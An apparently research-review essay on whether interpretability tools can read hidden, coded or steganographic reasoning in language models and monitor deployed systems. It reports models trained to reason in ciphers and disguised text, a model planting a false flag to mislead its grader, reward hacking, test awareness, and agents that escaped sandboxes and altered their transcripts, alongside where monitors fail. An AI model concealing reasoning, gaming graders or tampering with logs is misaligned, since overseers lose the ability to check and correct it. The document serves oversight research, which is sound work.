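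| Will Gemma issue a command to delete itself? | Probes |
| How confident will the model later say it is? | Probes and word counts on familiar data; text monitors on new data, but near chance |
| Did the user's opinion sway the model? | A text monitor, narrowly, on familiar data; word counts on new data |
| Did a professor's hint sway the model? | Text monitors on familiar data; a probe on new data |
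| Is this answer unusual for the model? | Text monitors on familiar data; nothing clearly above chance on new data |
| Is this reasoning unusually long for the model? | Text monitors, with one probe about level |
| How undecided is the model at this point? | A probe on familiar data; nothing on new data |
| Which sentences can be cut without changing the answer? | No practical method did well |

Methods other than language models performed best on six of the nine tasks, but not all of these methods look inside the model. Word counts use only the text. On the task about the user's opinion, probes and text monitors both fell to chance on new data, and word counts generalized best.

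The professor's hint is the closest of these to testing whether the written reasoning produced the answer. Ivanova and colleagues ran each question 50 times with the hint and 50 times without it to measure how often the hint changed the answer. They then tested how well each method could identify, from a single response, whether the model had followed the hint or reached the answer independently. On familiar data, the text monitors scored 0.77 and the best probe scored 0.66. On new data, which covered only 20 questions, a probe scored highest, at 0.67, while the monitor without examples fell to 0.46.

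The comparison favoured the probes, which were trained on thousands of labelled examples (46,160 in the task of predicting when the model would stop), whereas the text monitors had a handful or none. In that same task, the monitors predicted that the model was about to stop in 93 to 100% of cases on new data, when the true share was half. For Gemma's self-deletion, the monitors that gave a confidence score ranked the cases about as well as the probes did, but did worse because of the threshold they used to classify them.

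Ivanova and colleagues chose the tasks because text monitors struggle with them, so the tasks are also not a fair sample of what overseers need to know. They say that most of the tasks do not resemble realistic deployments, largely because text monitors already do well in realistic settings. In the task with the professor, the hint always pointed to the correct answer. When they tried hints that could be wrong, text monitors reached an AUROC above 96%, often just by checking whether the model's answer was right.

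## Can internal readings recover reasoning that is coded or disguised in the text?

A model that reasons in coded language puts its reasoning into the text, where a reader with the key could follow it, unlike a model that writes only a row of dots. An overseer without the key can either break the code or read the plain meaning from the model's internal activations as it writes.

The second option relies on the model converting coded text into plain meaning internally. Suppose a model has written a code word for "Illinois" and must next name the state's capital. The layers that look up capitals learned to do so from ordinary text, so the model has to convert the code word into something those layers can use, then convert the result back into code before writing it. Between the two conversions, the plain meaning should exist as a vector that a tool such as the logit lens could read.

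*The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that inputs with the same meaning in different languages have similar vectors in a model's intermediate layers, and that the logit lens can decode these vectors into words from the language that dominated the training text. If a model treats a cipher as one more language, coded reasoning should also produce vectors that the logit lens can decode into the dominant language.

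The model has to distinguish Illinois from Ohio, but it doesn't have to do so with a vector that resembles an English word. To keep track of whether a switch is on or off, for example, it could learn rules that apply directly to the code words and never translate them. So the argument above is stronger when coded reasoning draws on knowledge the model learned in plain language than when the reasoning is self-contained. Long training on a code could also change the middle layers until their vectors no longer resemble those for English words.

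### A model that reasons in ROT-13

In *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, Fang and Marks (2025) tested the argument on a model they had trained to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that shifts each letter 13 places through the alphabet. They started with a 70-billion-parameter Llama reasoning model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs and collected its responses to ordinary user prompts. They then converted the reasoning to ROT-13, left the final answers in English, and fine-tuned the model on about 85,500 of the converted responses.

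The test consisted of 50 questions, each asking for the capital of the state where a famous person was born or died. One described the person as the first American woman in space, so the model had to identify Sally Ride and then California before it could answer. The model gave the expected answer to 72% of the questions. Its coded reasoning named the expected person in 73.5% of cases and the expected state in 83.7%, allowing for small spelling errors. The answer key contains mistakes, such as placing the birth of Elizabeth Blackwell, a physician born in England, in New York. These don't affect the decoding results, because Fang and Marks compared the decoded text with what the model wrote.

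They applied the logit lens at every token of the coded reasoning and checked whether it gave the English translation of the word the model was completing. It did so most reliably in the intermediate to late layers, peaking around layer 58 of 80. The model has to turn the English word into cipher near the top of the network, so we expect the readings to get worse there.

In a second test, Fang and Marks built a probe for each person or state by recording the model's activations on the plain English name, then looked for similar activations during the coded reasoning. The similarity rose where the coded text discussed that person or state, most strongly around layer 20. This peak is compatible with the logit lens peak because the probes test for a concept under discussion, while the logit lens tests for a word the model is about to write.

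### From fragments to a transcript

To reconstruct whole chains of thought without using the key, Fang and Marks built a pipeline:

1. Take the logit lens's top token at each position, and drop repeated words.
2. Give the resulting string to a small language model, describe it as a corrupted transcript, and ask for a legible version.
3. Have a larger model grade the result from 0 to 10 for similarity to the true reasoning, which the grader sees in plain English.

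Transcripts from layer 58 scored much higher than those from layer 40. Averaging over several neighbouring layers hardly helped, but keeping only the tokens that the lens scored highly improved the results significantly. Fang and Marks call the final version's accuracy substantial, though they show the grades only in a chart. They also don't report how often the reconstruction had the right person and state, which would matter more to an overseer than overall similarity.

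In one example, a question about the president in 1905, layer 40 gives a jumble of fragments in several languages, including "Roosevelt" and "President". The filtered transcript from layer 58 contains "next need find out where Roosevelt was born", which is close to the original sentence. The original also explains that the capital is Albany, *not* New York City, but the filtered transcript omits the "not". A reader can easily correct this in a geography question, but in a plan the omission could reverse the meaning.

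The small model that tidies the transcript also adds information. In the Sally Ride example, it wrote that she was born in 1951 in Sacramento. The coded reasoning contained neither the year nor the birthplace, and the birthplace is wrong. The judge that decoded the filler tokens could also add facts from its own knowledge.

Another example is harder to classify. Asked about the secretary of state in 2009, the model reasoned in code about Hillary Clinton. The reconstruction begins with Condoleezza Rice serving under George W. Bush and switches to Clinton halfway through. The tidying model introduced Bush, but the fragment "Cond" already appeared several times near Clinton's name in the logit lens transcript. Rice held the office for the first weeks of 2009, so the fragment may be a trace of an answer that the model considered but never wrote, even in code. The grader would count the mention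 of Rice as an error because it compares the reconstruction only with the written reasoning.

### What a familiar cipher leaves untested

ROT-13 is common on the internet, so the model had probably seen it before. Fang and Marks could not get any of the open models they tested to reason in ROT-13 by prompting alone, but Claude 3.5 Haiku could reason in it when prompted, which suggests that ordinary training teaches a good deal about this cipher.

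The fine-tuning also made the English easy to find. Every coded sentence was a translation of one that the original model had written in English. The training made only limited changes to the weights and none to the output matrix, which the logit lens uses. The easiest solution was probably to keep reasoning in English and add a step that converts it to code. Fang and Marks acknowledge that their training may have favoured this solution, and that a code arising from reinforcement learning might not map easily onto English.

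They also did not intervene on the activations, so we don't know whether the English representations they read determined the next step. One could test this by replacing the representation of "Illinois" with that of "Ohio" in the middle layers while the model writes in code. If the model then wrote the coded form of "Columbus", its next step would depend on the English representation.

*ICL CIPHERS* (Fang, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) tested a cipher that no model could have memorised, by replacing words in the prompt with arbitrary other words. With 20 solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B judged whether product reviews were positive or negative with 72.3% accuracy when each word always had the same substitute, and 64.7% when the substitutes varied at random. The model had evidently learned something about the cipher.

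The logit lens results were less helpful. As the model saw more examples of a consistent substitution, its deeper layers began to rank the substitute above the original word. This shows only that the model learned which word to expect, which it could do without recovering the plain meaning. The researchers, however, interpret it as the model starting to understand the cipher. They also tried Patchscopes, without success. These results are weak evidence against the argument that the plain meaning is readable inside the model, since they come from a small model that saw the cipher only in its prompt. Still, the best evidence for that argument comes from a cipher that models probably already knew.

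Some reasoning has no plain-language original. *Thinking Without Words* (2026) describes models that reason in short sequences of invented tokens and develop new sequences through reinforcement learning. It leaves identifying the concepts these tokens represent to future work. Fang and Marks's grader would have no original to compare a decoding with, so researchers would have to test a proposed translation in another way, for instance by changing the supposed concept and checking whether the answer changes as predicted.

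### Getting the gist and getting it right

Schulz (2025), in *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring*, considers extracting a readable chain of thought from an unreadable one. Schulz argues that the readable version need not be a faithful account of everything the model computed, as long as the model cannot reason about a dangerous act without the monitor catching it. A decoder could therefore miss much of the reasoning and still be useful, but it would have to recover the dangerous parts accurately.

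In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Denamganaï (2026) tested how well tools that turn activations into text preserve such details. A natural language autoencoder uses one model to describe an activation vector in English and another to rebuild the vector from the description. Denamganaï took ordinary conversations, wrote a true account of each, and changed one or two claims to make false versions. A language model then had to pick out the true account, using either the description of a single activation or the full transcript.

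The score measured how much the evidence improved the ranking, from 0% for an uninformed baseline to 100% for a perfect ranking. Descriptions of the activations scored 12% for one model and about 25% for the other, compared with 92 to 100% for the transcript. Word lists from the logit lens scored at most 7%. The descriptions were much better at identifying which conversation an activation came from. Fang and Marks's pipeline should do better on details because it reads every position rather than just one, but nobody has run the same test on it.

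When reasoning is coded, the overseer can't rely on the transcript, and the decoder may also start using a code. Suppose the first model in the pair, which writes the description, consistently used "red" to mean "blue", and the second, which rebuilds the vector from that description, learned to reverse the swap. The rebuilt vector would be just as accurate, but a person reading the description would be wrong about the colour. Denamganaï proves that no measure of reconstruction accuracy can rule this out, and reports evidence of such codes in one of the two pairs tested.

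### How well can models reason in disguise?

In experiments, training pressure on written reasoning has led models to produce coded text. Whether it could also lead to steganographic reasoning depends partly on how hard that is to learn. Schulz and colleagues compared steganographic reasoning with sending hidden messages and with openly encoded reasoning, using examples in the prompt, reinforcement learning, and fine-tuning on correct demonstrations.

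Examples in the prompt were rarely enough to get models to reason in coded or disguised text. Eight frontier models had to track a ball under five moving cups while writing about something else. None did better with steganographic reasoning than when answering immediately, although GPT-5.5 did improve with openly encoded reasoning. The models typically recorded the first few hidden values correctly and then did no better than chance. Schulz and colleagues think the models worked out those first values in their activations and used the text only to record them, as they would when sending a message.

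A 35-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with reinforcement learning learned encoded reasoning almost immediately and hidden messages within about a hundred steps. After 760 steps of training in steganographic reasoning, it got 69% of the hidden values right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Fine-tuning on correct demonstrations worked better. The next table shows how many training steps each model needed to reach 95% accuracy on a running total with three possible values. All the models learned openly encoded reasoning within 200 steps.

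| Model | Hidden messages | Steganographic reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 500 | 10,200 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 700 | 6,800 |
| Inkling-Small | 1,100 | 3,000 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 1,000 | Not after 10,000 (39% correct) |
| Lightning-30B | 2,100 | Not after 21,000 (52% correct) |
| Inkling | 1,000 | Not after 2,000 (36% correct) |

Guessing would score 33%, so two of the three models that failed did barely better than chance. Inkling, the largest model, had a much shorter run than the other two that failed. Learning could also be abrupt. Qwen got no complete sequence right until step 4,300. It was still below 10% at around step 9,500 but passed 90% within about 900 more steps, so a developer who tested it at step 9,000 would have had little warning.

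The knapsack task described earlier was the exception. Of the nine models, only GPT-5.5 managed it from examples in the prompt. It got 92% of the hidden answers right, compared with 46% when it answered immediately. The small Qwen model learned the task within about twenty steps of reinforcement learning. A much larger Qwen model learned it even when training rewarded only the final hidden answer, not the steps leading to it, though its text looked more suspicious to the monitor.

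An earlier study reported a small gain from hidden reasoning in GPT-4.5. Schulz and colleagues tried to replicate it with seven models of similar ability and found a gain in two. Much of that gain occurred because the instructions for hiding the reasoning also explained the task better than the baseline prompt did. Some gain remained, but the hidden values could not have caused it, because the models recorded them in their text no more accurately than chance.

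In these experiments, the researchers taught the behaviour deliberately and used simple hidden tasks, which made it easier to learn than it would be in ordinary training. But they tested frontier models only with examples in the prompt, and they may have missed easier ways to disguise reasoning.

### Several jobs in one forward pass

Schulz and colleagues suggest that steganographic reasoning is hard because the model has to decode the last value, compute the next one, encode it and continue the cover text, all in a single forward pass. To send a message, the model only has to encode a value it already has while continuing the cover text. Openly encoded reasoning requires the same decoding, computing and encoding as steganographic reasoning, but there is no cover text to write.

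The model has to decode the hidden values, compute with them and encode the result in successively higher layers. It also has to work out how the cover text continues and choose a token that fits both. In the knapsack task, the choices that carry the hidden values are arbitrary, so the model needs to do almost no work on the cover text at those positions. Schulz and colleagues did not test this explanation directly. If it is right, greater depth might make steganographic reasoning easier, which is another reason to study it in looped models.

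Models' limited control over their written reasoning may be another obstacle. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* presented this limitation as reassuring for safety. But the November study by Pachocki and colleagues found that training can weaken this limitation.

### The experiment nobody has reported

No study appears to have traced the internal routes of a model that reasons steganographically. Schulz and colleagues changed a hidden value in the text and watched what followed. In the two knapsack models trained with reinforcement learning, 84% and 71% of the later values carried the error forward, so these models were mostly using what they had written. Nemotron-3-Super more often returned to the correct values on the running total, which suggests that it could recompute them without the text. This test requires already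 knowing where the hidden values are. *Detecting Steganographic Reasoning Capability via Transfer Learning Effects*, by Shiromani and co-authors, addresses the separate problem of whether a model can reason steganographically at all.

Fang and Marks's pipeline would probably not work on disguised text without changes. In ROT-13, an English word in the middle layers stands out because it differs from what the model writes. In steganographic text, the model is composing an ordinary answer, so the top-ranked token will usually belong to that answer. The hidden value would rank lower, if the lens can read it at all. Subtracting readings taken on similar text with no hidden task, much as Brauer and colleagues subtracted averages over the dots, might reveal it.

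Researchers could then test the reading with a patching experiment. They would replace the suspected hidden value in the middle layers with another and check whether the later hidden values and the final secret answer change accordingly while the cover text stays sensible. This is already possible because several of the models that learned steganographic reasoning have open weights.

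## Could such tracing serve as a monitor on deployed models?

In the experiments so far, researchers designed the runs and knew roughly what to look for. A monitor on a deployed model has to work on runs that were not set up in advance, usually without any information about what the model might be hiding or whether it is hiding anything.

Every forward pass contains some hidden reasoning, so the overseer needs to pick out concealed reasoning, meaning cases where knowing the missing step would change their view of why the model acted.

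Three signals might reveal unwritten reasoning. The activations may contain something that the text omits or contradicts, the answer may depend very little on the written steps, or an unusual amount of information may pass through positions that should contribute little, such as dots or line breaks. Researchers have looked for unstated content in frontier models and measured dependence on the written steps mostly in small or open ones. Nobody appears to have tested whether unusual information flow through such positions could be used to flag unwritten reasoning.

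### Content that the text omits or contradicts

To use such tracing as a monitor, an overseer needs a readout of the activations, a comparison with the text, and some evidence that the information found in the activations affected what the model did. Most omissions from the text are insignificant. For example, a model that answers a question in Spanish represents the language internally but rarely mentions it. A contradiction between the activations and the text is more informative than an omission.

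Some of the best examples come from Anthropic's audits of its own models. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a training task that Claude Mythos Preview had to complete without using macros. The model used one anyway and added the variable "No_macro_used", set to true, to its script. A natural language autoencoder, which turns an activation into English, described the variable as a trick to mislead the grader. None of this reasoning appeared in the model's output. A person reading the script could have found the false claim, but not the apparent motive.

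Another case shows how easily such a reading could cause undue alarm. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 an arithmetic problem and a calculation tool rigged to return 492 instead of the correct 491. Claude reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, although its instructions were to report results accurately. The readout mentioned deception, but only at the token where Claude misreported the tool's result. The researchers therefore think the model registered the discrepancy without having planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported the explanation that Claude had already worked out 491 and relied on that more than on the tool.

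In their most complete test, the prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers, and the user then asked for a random odd number. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, but the reward appeared in the readout. The researchers edited the readout to describe a penalty instead, converted both versions back into vectors, and added the difference to the activations at a single token of the prompt. This produced more odd answers than adding a random vector did, which links an unstated consideration to the model's choice in a way that a readout alone cannot. However, small changes to the prompt can remove the behaviour, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

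### An answer that ignores the written steps

The CoT Mediation Index tries to measure this signal, but its evidence comes from 20 questions and fairly small models. Nobody has reported using such a check on deployed models. *Foundation Models for Oversight* (Steinhardt, 2026) includes one in a research plan for Transluce, an organisation that studies AI oversight. The plan is to train a model on many experiments about another model, so that people can ask the trained model, for instance, whether a chain of thought contributed to an answer or only justified one already settled.

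Checking by intervention takes a lot of compute. For a model with 60 layers, the index requires at least 120 patched runs per answer, because each layer needs one run on the reasoning tokens and one on control tokens. A company could do this for a few suspicious answers but not for every answer.

A monitor based on such tracing would also flag many harmless responses. Boppana and colleagues' probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with high confidence throughout 41% of its MMLU responses, and an alarm based on the probe would flag all of them. The monitor could also miss a misleading explanation that the model did use, such as Claude's invented cosine of 0.8.

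The check makes more sense when a model gives a reason for a consequential act. If an agent writes that it deleted a file because the file was a duplicate, the check can replace the representation of "duplicate" with that of "only copy". If the agent would still delete the file, the stated reason probably wasn't why it deleted the file, or at least wasn't necessary.

### Traffic through uninformative positions

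Brauer and colleagues found an example of such traffic in DeepSeek V3, where information passes from the question to the dots to the answer. In the middle layers, the dots put 5 to 12% of their attention on the question, and at layer 40 the later dots put about 19 to 23% on earlier ones. A monitor could in principle learn the normal pattern of traffic and flag runs in which tokens with no relevant content receive and pass on a lot of information.

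A monitor that relied on attention weights alone would be unreliable, because attention sinks also draw large weights. Brauer and colleagues needed KV-cache transplants to distinguish the dots from sinks, and a monitor would need a similar test or some measure of what the value vectors contribute. Even then, filler can affect the answer without carrying information about the question, as Qwen3-235B's gains from blocked filler showed.

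It is also hard to know where to look. A text monitor could flag a row of fifty dots without access to the activations. A model could do the same unwritten reasoning while processing ordinary words, where tracing would be more useful, but the normal flow of information there is also much heavier. In a run of 10,000 tokens, each attention head has about 50 million pairs of positions to compare. Unusual information flow is probably best used to decide where to apply the other tools.

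### Most alarms would be false

Even a good detector can produce mostly false alarms if what it detects is rare. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model conceals its reasoning in one run out of 10,000, and that a monitor catches 95% of those runs and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million runs, the monitor would catch 95 of the 100 that involve concealment and wrongly flag 9,999 of the other 999,900. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, would be real.

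| Concealing runs caught | Innocent runs flagged | Real alarms per million runs | False alarms per million runs | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | 100 | 49% |
| 40% | 5% | 40 | 49,995 | 0.08% |

The last row uses roughly the rates that Chrabąszcz, Szymczyk and colleagues reported for harmful responses that followed a safe-looking chain of thought. Their task was different, but these rates give some idea of how far current methods are from the second row.

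These rates are per run, and a probe that reads every token can make many errors in each run. If its errors were independent, a probe that misfired on one token in a million would still flag about 1% of benign runs of 10,000 tokens. Real errors tend to cluster, because a probe that misfires on one line of a crime novel will probably misfire on the next. Clustering reduces the number of runs flagged but concentrates the false alarms on particular users and topics.

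The usual remedy is a cascade, in which a low-compute probe checks every run and passes suspicious ones to a slower judge. Suppose the judge keeps 90% of the real alarms from the first row and dismisses 99% of the false ones. About 86 real alarms and 100 false ones remain, so 46% of the remaining alarms are real. If the judge makes some of the same mistakes as the probe and dismisses only 90% of the false alarms, that share falls to 8%.

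Concealed reasoning poses a further problem for a cascade. The judge that reviews the probe's flags is often a language model that reads the transcript, which looks harmless when the reasoning is concealed. The judge could therefore dismiss the cases the probe was meant to catch. It would also need evidence from the activations, such as a description of what the monitored model represented at the tokens where the probe fired.

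### Probes already in use

Developers have started to build such cascades. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the layers of the company's internal monitoring system: activation probes, a reviewing model, an investigative agent, an automated investigation, and finally people who respond.

According to *AI safety at the frontier*, a roundup of research papers from January 2026, Anthropic and Google DeepMind both use probes first and pass difficult cases to a language model. Anthropic's probe reads all layers over a whole exchange and screens for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind's reads one middle layer, covers only the user's input, and screens for cyberattacks. In Google DeepMind's tests, existing jailbreaks still worked more than 1% of the time against every method. Both systems target misuse, where the user's request is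 often evidence, and neither has to find a motive that the model left out of its explanation.

A closer case is reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies this behaviour and probes that can detect it in real time. If the signal is also reliable in other settings, a probe could detect a coding agent exploiting the grader even when the agent's written reasoning discussed only the program. But such a probe covers a type of misconduct that the developer already knows about and can collect examples of.

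Probes may also get worse as models and tasks change. *Rogue AI agents*, a post on LessWrong, describes the UK AI Security Institute's work on sandbagging. Deception probes did well at first, while a monitor with access only to the model's outward behaviour got worse as the tasks became harder. The probes' performance also declined in later experiments with larger models and harder tasks. A developer can't assume that a probe validated on one model will work as well on its successor.

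### What to keep for an audit

Some checks are too slow to run while a model is working, so the developer would have to do them afterwards. The obvious approach is to save all the activations. For an illustrative model with 60 layers, vectors of 7,000 numbers and two bytes per number, each token takes

60 × 7,000 × 2 = 840,000 bytes, or 0.84 MB

Storing one vector per layer for each token takes 8.4 GB for a run of 10,000 tokens, while the text might take 40 kB, about 200,000 times less. A million such runs would fill 8.4 petabytes, not counting the attention heads' keys and values. In *Unread, Not Unreadable*, Henry (2026) considers it infeasible to keep everything and recommends probes for specific concepts.

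Saving one layer instead of 60 reduces the 8.4 GB to 140 MB, and saving a single probe score per token reduces it to a few tens of kilobytes. A developer could also keep full activations for a random sample of runs and for those that trigger an alarm. A random sample helps estimate how often problems occur but will usually miss any particular rare problem. If one run in 10,000 is bad, a 1% sample of a million runs will contain about one of the hundred bad runs.

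Many audits, however, don't require stored activations, because a transformer given the same tokens and weights computes nearly the same activations again. An auditor can run the saved tokens back through the model in one pass and read or patch any activations of interest. Small numerical differences could matter in borderline cases, but rerunning the model costs far less than storing petabytes of activations that may never be used.

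This can fail if nobody can run the model, because its activations then can't be recomputed. In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Henry recounts that investigators from METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and worked mainly from about 1,300 transcripts. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

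The transcripts were not fully reliable. Some agents had researched how to falsify or delete them, and METR found small alterations in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated. Rerunning the model on an altered transcript produces activations for the altered text, not for what the model originally read and wrote. Auditing by rerunning therefore requires both the saved weights and a token log that agents cannot change.

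OpenAI concluded that its existing chain-of-thought monitor, had it been running, would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The incident is therefore not evidence that detecting the problem required reading activations.

### Turning activations into sentences

A probe gives a score for a concept chosen in advance. A natural language autoencoder can bring up something nobody thought to ask about. Its two halves, the verbalizer that writes the description and the reconstructor that rebuilds the activation, are modified copies of the model under study. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction. With h for the original activation and ĥ for the reconstructed one, the quality measure is

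Fraction of variance explained = 1 − average ‖h − ĥ‖² / average ‖h − mean h‖²

Always guessing the average activation would score 0, and a perfect reconstruction would score 1. The versions that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested reached 0.6 to 0.8, so part of the activation is missing from the description, and one can't tell from the score which part.

The descriptions also contain invented details. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a substantial rate of false claims, which further training did not reduce. Claims were more reliable when they were about the general subject rather than specific details, or when they recurred at neighbouring tokens. But the researchers could check only claims about the input, because there is no text to compare with a claim that, for example, the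 model suspects a trap.

Denamganaï's test showed the same weakness with details. Unlike Denamganaï, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little evidence that the two copies had developed a private code. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the quality of the reconstruction only slightly.

Activation oracles, a related tool, let a researcher ask questions about an activation, such as whether the model thinks it is being evaluated. This is convenient when the overseer has a specific worry, but the question can bias the answer. In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests, simply rewording the question shifted scores by up to 10% in either direction. One oracle, asked about a request to bypass electronic locks, confidently gave an unrelated explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers warn that their simple training recipe probably made these problems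 worse.

### How well do the translations work in audits?

Anthropic has used the autoencoders to look for unspoken test awareness, which can make a model's good behaviour in safety tests less informative. The researchers took 50 random tokens from the model's response in each transcript and counted the transcript as showing awareness if any description referred to a test. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports signs of awareness in 16% of tests for destructive actions during coding and 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark. The rate was below 1% in ordinary conversations from users who had agreed to share their data.

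The readout also classified two of 50 transcripts from internal coding sessions as showing awareness of being tested. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so the readout had detected the topic of testing rather than a belief that the model was being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also made the tests more realistic and changed the model's internal representation of being tested. Measured awareness moved in the expected direction, although some of the differences were small. The measure is therefore useful for comparing two versions of a test, but it does not give the probability that the model believed it was being tested.

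The method also missed awareness that the model had written down. On a test of whether Claude would resort to blackmail, suspicion appeared more often in the text than in the descriptions. The relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long, so random sampling could easily miss it. If a passage takes up 20 of 5,000 tokens, 50 random picks have an 18% chance of hitting it. But the suspicion was missing even from the descriptions of tokens right next to it, so reading every token might not have solved the problem.

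In another test, AI agents investigated a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that researchers had trained to exploit flaws in the model that scores its responses. Agents with the autoencoder found the underlying motive in 12 to 15% of attempts without seeing the training data, compared with less than 3% with other interpretability tools. This was an improvement, but most attempts still failed. The results also depended on the layer: an autoencoder trained just before the middle of the network could reveal the motive, while one trained two thirds of the way up revealed individual habits but not what connected them.

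Each activation takes about 500 tokens to describe, so describing every token of a 10,000-token run at one layer would require about five million tokens of output. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider this impractical for longer transcripts, and it takes too much compute to do for every token of a training run. It makes more sense to use an autoencoder late in a cascade, after a probe has picked out a few tokens to examine.

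Anthropic now also uses activation-to-text tools outside such audits, as the basis of monitors in production. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says these tools are not reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Lindsey also explains that the company's interpretability team has turned from seeking a complete account of how networks work to research that can help safety soon, partly because Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

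### Opaque text and an auditable model

Optimists respond to worries about hidden reasoning by arguing that an auditor can read more than the text. In Brauer and colleagues' words, "hidden from the output is not the same as hidden from us". They recovered most of the intermediate values in their filler experiments, and they suggest judging monitorability by everything the model computes. Henry adds that a model must represent a concept in some form before it can act on or avoid that concept, and that reading this representation doesn't require the model's cooperation.

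Henry's main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model took no misaligned actions in 100 scenarios and expressed suspicion that it was being tested in more than 80% of them. Anthropic's researchers then weakened the internal directions that they associated with this suspicion. The model now took misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though under most settings the rate stayed between 0 and 5%. Random directions had no such effect. Even the altered model did no worse than its predecessor, whose rate was about 11%, and Anthropic thinks that recognising a test mostly reminded Claude of its principles. Still, the intervention showed that the original score of zero depended on those internal directions, which could not be seen from the score alone.

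The UK AI Security Institute is more cautious. Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues (2026), in *Loss of Oversight*, drew on interviews with 25 experts and identified more than twenty ways present oversight could weaken. In May they called methods that read a model's internals a "promising backstop", but not yet mature enough to compensate for losses elsewhere. Simple probes were beginning to enter production, while more advanced tools remained experimental. They considered the chain of thought the most informative signal available.

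The AI Security Institute's view had not changed much by December, when Taylor and colleagues published new measurements of how models were becoming harder to monitor. The accompanying post, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, concludes that other methods cannot yet fully replace visible reasoning. The Institute's primer adds that many monitoring techniques are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

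These positions are compatible. Brauer and colleagues showed that some hidden reasoning is readable on tasks where each step is a number or a name. The Institute is asking whether a company can depend on such readings when the model's written text no longer helps, which requires a known miss rate on realistic tasks. Nobody has published a miss rate for concealed reasoning, partly because it is hard to collect realistic cases where the true motive is known.

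An imperfect internal monitor can still be worth running if it makes different mistakes from a text monitor. Suppose the text monitor misses 10 out of 100 bad runs and the internal monitor catches 4 of those. Using both reduces the misses to 6, which may justify some more false alarms. The improvement doesn't justify letting the chain of thought become less informative, because the internal monitor would then have to catch many more cases alone.

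### What the tools may not see

The logit lens can rank only tokens in the model's vocabulary, and no single token expresses a goal such as appearing cooperative until an audit is over. Such a goal might show up as tokens like "audit" and "wait", but these could equally come from an agent scheduling a legitimate audit.

Descriptions in full sentences aren't limited to one token, but they may miss information that the model can't put into words. For example, a model trained to misbehave when it sees a secret trigger may be unable to describe the trigger, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues don't know how much important information the descriptions miss for this reason. A probe can detect a concept that has no name, but someone has to supply training examples, and the same direction may mean something else in a new setting. Henry cites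 a neuron in BERT, an older language model, that seemed to encode one simple concept until researchers tried a different dataset. Training a model against an internal monitor can also weaken that monitor.

Outsiders can't check a company's claim that nothing suspicious appeared in the activations of a closed model such as GPT-6 Astra. As a partial solution, Henry suggests running a smaller open-weight model on the same inputs and reading its activations instead. This could reveal that a prompt looks like a test or that a task invites cheating, but not what the closed model noticed or why it acted. The substitute is likely to be least informative where the closed model is more capable. Even with open weights, few outside groups have enough computing power to examine a model as large as Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters.

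### Are looped models harder to read?

Recurrent depth could make a model's intermediate states easier to read. A looped model feeds the output of its repeated layers back into those same layers, so the vectors at the end of each loop must be in a form that the layers can use as input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues saw something like this in their small models, where looping made the bridge entity's middle vector more similar to its input vector. A tool that works after one loop may therefore work after the others.

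If a model learns to stop after different numbers of loops, its state at each possible stopping point has to be good enough to produce a token. An overseer can read these provisional tokens and see where they change. In an informal test of Ouro 2.6B, the top token was the same after every loop at more than 95% of positions. The positions where it changed are natural places to look for extra reasoning, although many of the changes affected only phrasing.

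One provisional token per loop is still much less informative than a written sentence. It doesn't explain why the prediction changed, and a model could do a lot of work on a later step while its prediction for the next word stayed the same. A model that always runs the same number of loops also has less need to keep its intermediate states ready for output. Reading every loop reliably would lower the model's opaque serial depth, but the results on Ouro are far from showing that this can be done.

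Looping also increases the resources that tracing needs. Saving every intermediate vector of Ouro-Thinking takes as much space as it would for an ordinary 192-layer model of the same width. The same attention head can do different work on each loop, so a patch has to specify the loop as well as the layer and position. If the loops share a cache, blocking connections only from lower to higher loops would miss part of the route.

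A fair comparison would test a looped and an ordinary transformer of equal effective depth and similar ability on questions with known hidden steps. Researchers could measure how many steps a readout recovers and how often replacing a step changes the answer as predicted. Huginn and Ouro have public weights, so researchers could run the looped half without access to Astra.
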